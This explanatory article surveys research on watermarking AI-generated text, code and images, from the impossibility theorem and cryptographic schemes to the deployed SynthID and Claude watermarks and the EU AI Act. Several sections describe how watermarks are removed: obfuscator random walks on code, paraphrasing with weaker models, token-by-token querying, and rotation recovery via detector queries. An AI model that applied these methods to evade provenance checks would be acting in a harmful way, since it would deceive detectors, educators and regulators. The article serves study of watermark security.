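Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that an attacker can always get from one good answer to another through small edits without losing quality along the way. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and two of the good answers are *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*. To turn one into the other through small edits, the attacker would have to pass through mixtures of the two, most of which would be muddled. If every intermediate version has to be as good as the original, there may be no path between the two stories. The team notes that larger edits, or temporary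 drops in quality, might connect them.

However, the attacker may not have to leave the island. There are countless ways to tell the story of *Star Wars* well, and a watermark that depends on word choice marks only a small share of them. The attacker could remove it by moving among those versions without changing the plot. The islands protect a watermark only if the key influences which island the model starts on, for example by determining the plot, because every version on that island might then carry the mark.

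### Computer code

*Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on code watermarks, first argues that the 2023 theorem doesn't carry over to them because the attacker can't have a quality oracle. (Its first author, Gehao Zhang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, is not the Hanlin Zhang of the theorem.) The oracle would have to determine whether a program does what the prompt asked. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A perfect judge is therefore impossible even for the prompt "Generate a program that halts".

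They add that approximate checking takes a lot of computation. EvalPlus, a tool for testing generated code, has a leading model write about 30 inputs for each task, then spends up to an hour producing 1,000 more. It also starts from a correct solution, which an attacker might not have. Checking a program could therefore take more computation than writing it.

Rice's theorem rules out a judge that is right about every program, but an attacker only has to judge small changes to one program. Programmers do this every day with tests, and Gehao Zhang and colleagues themselves measure the quality of code by whether it passes a set of tests. The objection about the resources this judging takes is more serious, but an attacker can avoid the problem by making only changes known in advance to preserve the program's behaviour.

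Their own attack works this way. They used obfuscators, ordinary software tools that make a program hard to read without changing what it does, and modelled the process as a random walk among equivalent programs. They tested three watermarks, including the green-list scheme and Google's SynthID, on code from Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B. Before the attack, all three had settings with an AUROC above 0.9 on Llama's code. Afterwards, all but 9 of 1,280 results lay between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

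The walk cannot reach every good program, so the proof needs an extra assumption, which Gehao Zhang and colleagues call distribution consistency. It says that the detector's results on each island are distributed as they are across good programs in general. They checked this for 1,620 strongly marked programs by taking 30 random walks from each one. In 96.1% of cases, the resulting z-scores did not differ significantly from those expected of unmarked code. Even if the assumption always held, about 5% of cases would show a significant difference by chance, so the result fits the assumption well, although 30 samples per program could miss a small bias.

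Obfuscated code is hard to read, and the team acknowledges that passing tests is only one part of quality. A student who handed in such a program would probably have to explain it. The team also sketches a watermark that should survive obfuscators. The key would influence which of several equivalent library functions the model calls, and obfuscators usually leave those calls alone. Every program the attacker could produce with an obfuscator would then still carry the mark. To remove it, the attacker would need to be about as capable with those functions as the model that wrote the program.

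### An attacker weaker than the model

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues stress that their attacker is weaker than the watermarked model. The mathematics doesn't require this, but the result would otherwise be trivial because, as Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, an attacker with an equally good unmarked model could ignore the watermarked answer and generate a new one. The T5 control showed that the attacker in the 2023 text experiment was weaker than the watermarked model. In the 2025 study, an 8-billion-parameter model paraphrased sentences written by a 70-billion-parameter model.

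Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the condition harder to meet. The watermarks in these experiments are applied as each token is sampled, so whoever runs the model can leave them out. Harel-Canada and colleagues used the same Llama 3.1 70B model to generate 270 watermarked texts and 90 unwatermarked ones for comparison.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watermark everything the model writes. Anthropic's Claude has a new watermark, which the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka explained in an August 2026 lecture. But a student with a watermarked essay from Claude can give the same assignment to an open-weight model that doesn't watermark its output, and needs neither oracle if the new essay would earn the same grade.

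The theorem matters most for work that only the watermarked model can do well. To attack the watermark on such work, the attacker needs tools that can judge and edit answers those tools could not have written. Edelman and colleagues expect such tools to become easier to find as AI improves. But the judges' poor results in 2025 suggest that by the time an unmarked model can reliably judge such an answer, it may also be able to write one.

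## What weak watermarks can guarantee, and their use in 2026

The impossibility theorem concerns strong watermarks. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated set of changes, and cryptographers have proved exact guarantees for several such sets. They began this work in June 2023, five months before the theorem, and first aimed to protect the quality of the text.

### A watermark that nobody can notice without the key

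The green-list watermark favours some words over others, which may make the text worse, and anyone who collects enough output can notice the bias. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, found a way to embed a signal without a noticeable bias. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after sending both many prompts of its choice.

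This definition also protects quality. If the watermarked answers were worse by any measure a computer can evaluate efficiently, an observer could use that measure to tell the two models apart.

The scheme keeps the model's probabilities the same and changes only the source of the randomness. It writes each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and chooses one bit at a time. Suppose the next bit should be 1 with 70% probability. The program takes a number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is at most 0.7. In the watermarked model, u comes from a pseudorandom function, whose values look random to anyone without the key.

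The detector recomputes each u and adds ln(1/u) to a score for every 1 in the text and ln(1/(1 − u)) for every 0. In unmarked text, each bit adds 1 on average. In marked text, the average is 1 + ln 2 × H, where H is the bit's entropy, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a bit with only one possible value. A coin-toss bit therefore adds about 1.69 on average, while a bit with only one possible value adds 1, the same as in unmarked text, and so doesn't help detection.

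If u depended only on the position in the text, the same prompt would always produce the same answer, and an observer would notice. Each answer therefore needs its own label to feed into the function, and the detector must be able to find that label in the text. The scheme begins every answer with ordinary randomness and keeps a running total of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the bit it has just drawn. An unlikely bit adds a lot to the total, and a bit with probability 1 adds nothing. When the total reaches a threshold λ, the text so far becomes the label and the program starts using the key. The probability that two answers share a label is at most about 2^−λ. The detector doesn't know where the label ends, so it tries every opening of the text as the label.

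An answer with too little entropy never reaches the threshold, so it stays unmarked. Christ and colleagues prove that any undetectable scheme has this limitation. If a scheme marks answers with only t bits of entropy, an observer can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t, which is feasible when t is small.

A second version of the scheme picks a new label whenever it has gathered enough fresh entropy. Its detector can recognise any unbroken passage of the original answer that contains enough entropy, even if someone has cut away the rest. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the required amount as (8/ln 2) × λ√L bits of entropy for a passage of L bits. With λ = 50, even a passage of completely random bits would have to be about 333,000 bits long, or nearly 20,000 tokens, to meet this requirement. The detector may work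 on much shorter passages, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Hiding a mark and keeping it are different problems

The substring guarantee applies only when a long passage stays intact, so it does not cover text in which someone has changed words throughout. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing, word substitution and translation can remove their watermark, though this may lower the text's quality.

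They also prove that an undetectable watermark cannot resist every attack. Their argument assumes that the user can dictate how the model's answer begins. Because the watermark is undetectable, the first token the model adds to any such beginning must have almost the same distribution as in the unwatermarked model. A user can build a whole text from these first tokens by requesting one token at a time and supplying the text so far as the next beginning. The result is distributed like unmarked text, so a detector with a low false positive rate will not flag it. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token text produced this way would have cost about $960 instead of $0.48.

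A watermark's undetectability limits what an observer can learn from a model's answers. This is separate from its resistance to removal, which limits what an attacker can achieve by changing them. The Unigram watermark withstands some edits, but an observer with enough text can work out which words are on its fixed green list. Christ and colleagues' watermark is much harder to detect, but scattered edits break it more easily.

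Their result is therefore compatible with the impossibility theorem. The random walk in that proof does not require finding the watermark, so hiding it better gives no protection.

### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, traced the weakness of the 2023 schemes to a trade-off. In a simple version of these schemes, each piece of evidence depends on a run of ℓ unchanged bits, so the watermark tolerates changes to far fewer than one bit in ℓ. With shorter runs, the watermark would tolerate more changes, but runs begin to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples, and the repeats reveal the watermark. With ℓ = 40, repeats appear after about a million samples, yet the watermark cannot tolerate changes to one bit in 40.

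Their solution is a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can recover it after some bits have flipped. The redundancy normally forms a visible pattern, but the codewords of a pseudorandom code look random to anyone without the decoding key.

The watermarked model draws a fresh codeword for each answer and uses its bits in place of random ones. If the next bit of text should be 1 with probability p, and p is at most 1/2, the model writes a 0 when the codeword bit is 0, and a 1 with probability 2p when the codeword bit is 1. For p above 1/2, the rule is the mirror image. Half of the codeword bits are 1, so the text bit is still 1 with probability p. At p = 0.5, the text bit always equals the codeword bit. At p = 0.3 they agree 80% of the time, and at p = 0.01 only 51% of the time.

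The text is thus a damaged copy of the codeword, and the detector passes it straight to the decoder, without needing the prompt or the model. The decoding key is a list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions, and an undamaged codeword has an even number of 1s in those positions. (The real codes contain some deliberate errors too.) Unmarked text passes half the checks by chance. If a share e of the codeword's bits has flipped at random, it passes a check on t positions with probability

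1/2 + (1 − 2e)^t / 2

With 10,000 checks on five positions each and 20% of the bits flipped, the watermarked text passes about 5,389. Unmarked text would pass 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so the surplus is nearly eight standard deviations. The real codes use more positions per check as the codeword gets longer, because otherwise an observer could find the checks by trying every combination of positions. Their secrecy depends on the assumption that certain problems are hard, chiefly telling noisy codewords of a random linear code from random bits.

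Christ and Gunn prove that the watermark survives any constant rate of random substitutions below one half, as long as the text has enough entropy. If the text also repeats few words, a second version survives random deletions too. But detection at high error rates requires long texts. If 40% of the bits in the example had flipped, the surplus would fall to fewer than two checks in 10,000, and the detector would need about 59,000 times as many checks for the same level of confidence.

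A paraphraser's changes are not random, and an attacker can also make more changes than the code tolerates. A text written without the key matches the codeword in about half its bits, which is just outside the guarantee, and the random walk in the 2023 proof leads to such a text. Christ and Gunn describe Zhang and colleagues' result as an argument that already having an answer makes it easier to sample a random one, so a watermarked model "necessarily provides some assistance in generating un-watermarked text". This claim is milder than the theorem's title, but it fits the T5 control experiment well.

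### A ceiling that needs no oracles

Three of Zhang's coauthors, Danilo Francati, Daniele Venturi and Giuseppe Ateniese, later wrote *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* with Yevin Nikhel Goonatilake and Shubham Vivek Pawar. They asked how much damage any such code could survive. If an attacker replaces every bit with a random one, half the bits change on average, and the resulting string retains nothing of the original. A detector that flagged it would have to flag other random strings too.

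Therefore, no watermark of this kind can both have a low false positive rate and reliably survive changes to more than half of its encoded bits. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. The team constructed codes that work at every rate of change below this limit, so the limit cannot be lowered.

This proof needs neither a quality oracle nor a perturbation oracle, but it does not show that the output keeps its quality after the attack. Random bits would turn an essay into gibberish. The limit applies to the encoded symbols, which need not be words. If a scheme assigns one secret bit to each token, a random replacement token has the same bit as the original half the time, so the attacker would have to replace nearly every token to reach the limit.

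Watermarks in images can be easier to damage without visibly harming the picture. The team tested a watermark for Stable Diffusion that hides a pseudorandom code in the signs of the random numbers the generator starts from. Cropping and resizing a picture flipped about half of the signs that the detector recovered, and the decoder consistently failed, although the picture looked intact. This is a serious weakness in that watermark, but it does not directly test the theorem, which concerns independent changes to each symbol. Cropping shifts the whole picture, and a detector that could undo the shift might still find the mark.

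### Newer proofs and the attackers they cover

Later schemes have stronger guarantees, but each still has a stated scope. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme that withstands a limited number of edits and a separate theoretical scheme that is provably undetectable. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines robustness relative to a chosen test of closeness between two texts. It also covers forgery, where someone tries to make the detector flag a text that is not close to anything the model wrote.

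These guarantees also still require entropy. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) assumes enough of it, and *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) guarantees robustness only for answers that contain a long enough passage in which a certain share of the tokens was hard to predict.

The guarantee closest to a proof against removal came in October 2026, for image generators, in Lee and Chang's *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. In earlier schemes, a watermark could be undetectable while the boundary between what the detector flags and what it passes was still known. An attacker could then push a marked image's starting numbers straight towards that boundary. One earlier defence hid the boundary with a secret rotation of those numbers, but Lee and Chang show that an attacker who can query the detector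 can recover the rotation and use it against every later image. Their scheme adds a new transformation for each image.

The theorem covers a class of attackers called REM2. These attackers have realistic (formally, polynomial) computing time and many marked and unmarked samples. They may send the detector many queries, but only as a batch prepared in advance. They then receive a new marked sample to alter within a fixed distortion budget. Under the theorem, no REM2 attacker does noticeably better than someone who adds random noise with a budget √2 times as large.

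This guarantee is much stronger than surviving a few edits, but it still doesn't make the scheme a strong watermark. The budget limits how far the attacker can move the starting numbers, while the impossibility theorem limits only how much quality the attacker can lose. An equally good picture can start from entirely different numbers. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who choose each query after seeing the answer to the last one.

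### What Google and Anthropic have deployed

The watermarks now in use have no such proofs against removal. Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026), the key and a few preceding words determine each choice between plausible next words. Google found no statistically significant difference between user ratings of watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers. Anthropic says readers can't detect the pattern, which is a weaker claim than cryptographic undetectability.

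The mark is also fragile because it depends on preceding words. Anthropic does not say how many, but suppose it is four. If someone replaced a fifth of the words at random, only about a third of the positions would keep both their original word and the four before it.

Anthropic says light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* is more cautious, saying the mark "may persist through some editing" and may be undetectable after heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation. Neither statement specifies what share of the words can change or how often the detector flags unmarked text. The mark survives copying and pasting, which meets the minimum for a weak watermark, but Anthropic promises nothing definite beyond that.

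Christ and Gunn had already called watermarks that rely on unbroken runs of text "easily removable by simple attacks". They were writing about the 2023 schemes and Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic says its own watermark belongs to the family that began with Aaronson's. Christ and Gunn did not test SynthID-Text, but Gehao Zhang and colleagues reduced detection of its watermark in computer code to near chance.

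Anthropic replies that people can get around the watermark "to some extent", and that after a complete rewrite it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person rewrites the text, but if another model does, as in the 2023 attack, the text is still entirely AI-generated.

Lee and Chang raise a different concern, about who can use the detector. They point out that Google already gives the public access to a SynthID detector and that Anthropic has announced a detection service. For now, Anthropic offers text detection only in a private preview, to some businesses and to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. This restriction makes it harder for attackers to query the detector, but it also prevents most people who receive a text from checking it.

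### The marking duty in the EU

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to make AI output detectable by machine. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes the legal standard that marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

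Because of the words "technically feasible", the Act does not require a strong watermark, which the 2023 theorem rules out under its assumptions. Article 50(2) also does not specify which changes a mark must survive, so it does not define a weak watermark in the technical sense.

The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply. The signatories, about 190 by Anthropic's count, must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though, according to the Code, the result may be less reliable than for very long text. Because text detectors have lower "reliability and robustness", signatories may limit access to verified experts until better detectors become standard. Storing outputs for later matching, as Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023, is optional and not sufficient by itself. Tools for removing watermarks exist, but signatories may not offer or promote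 them.

A fact-checker can still test text that someone has pasted unchanged, and a business can check its own output before publishing it. A missing mark proves little, since the text may be too short, heavily edited or written by another company's model. A detected mark does not prove authorship either. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English, the English version carries the watermark because Claude chose every word of the translation.
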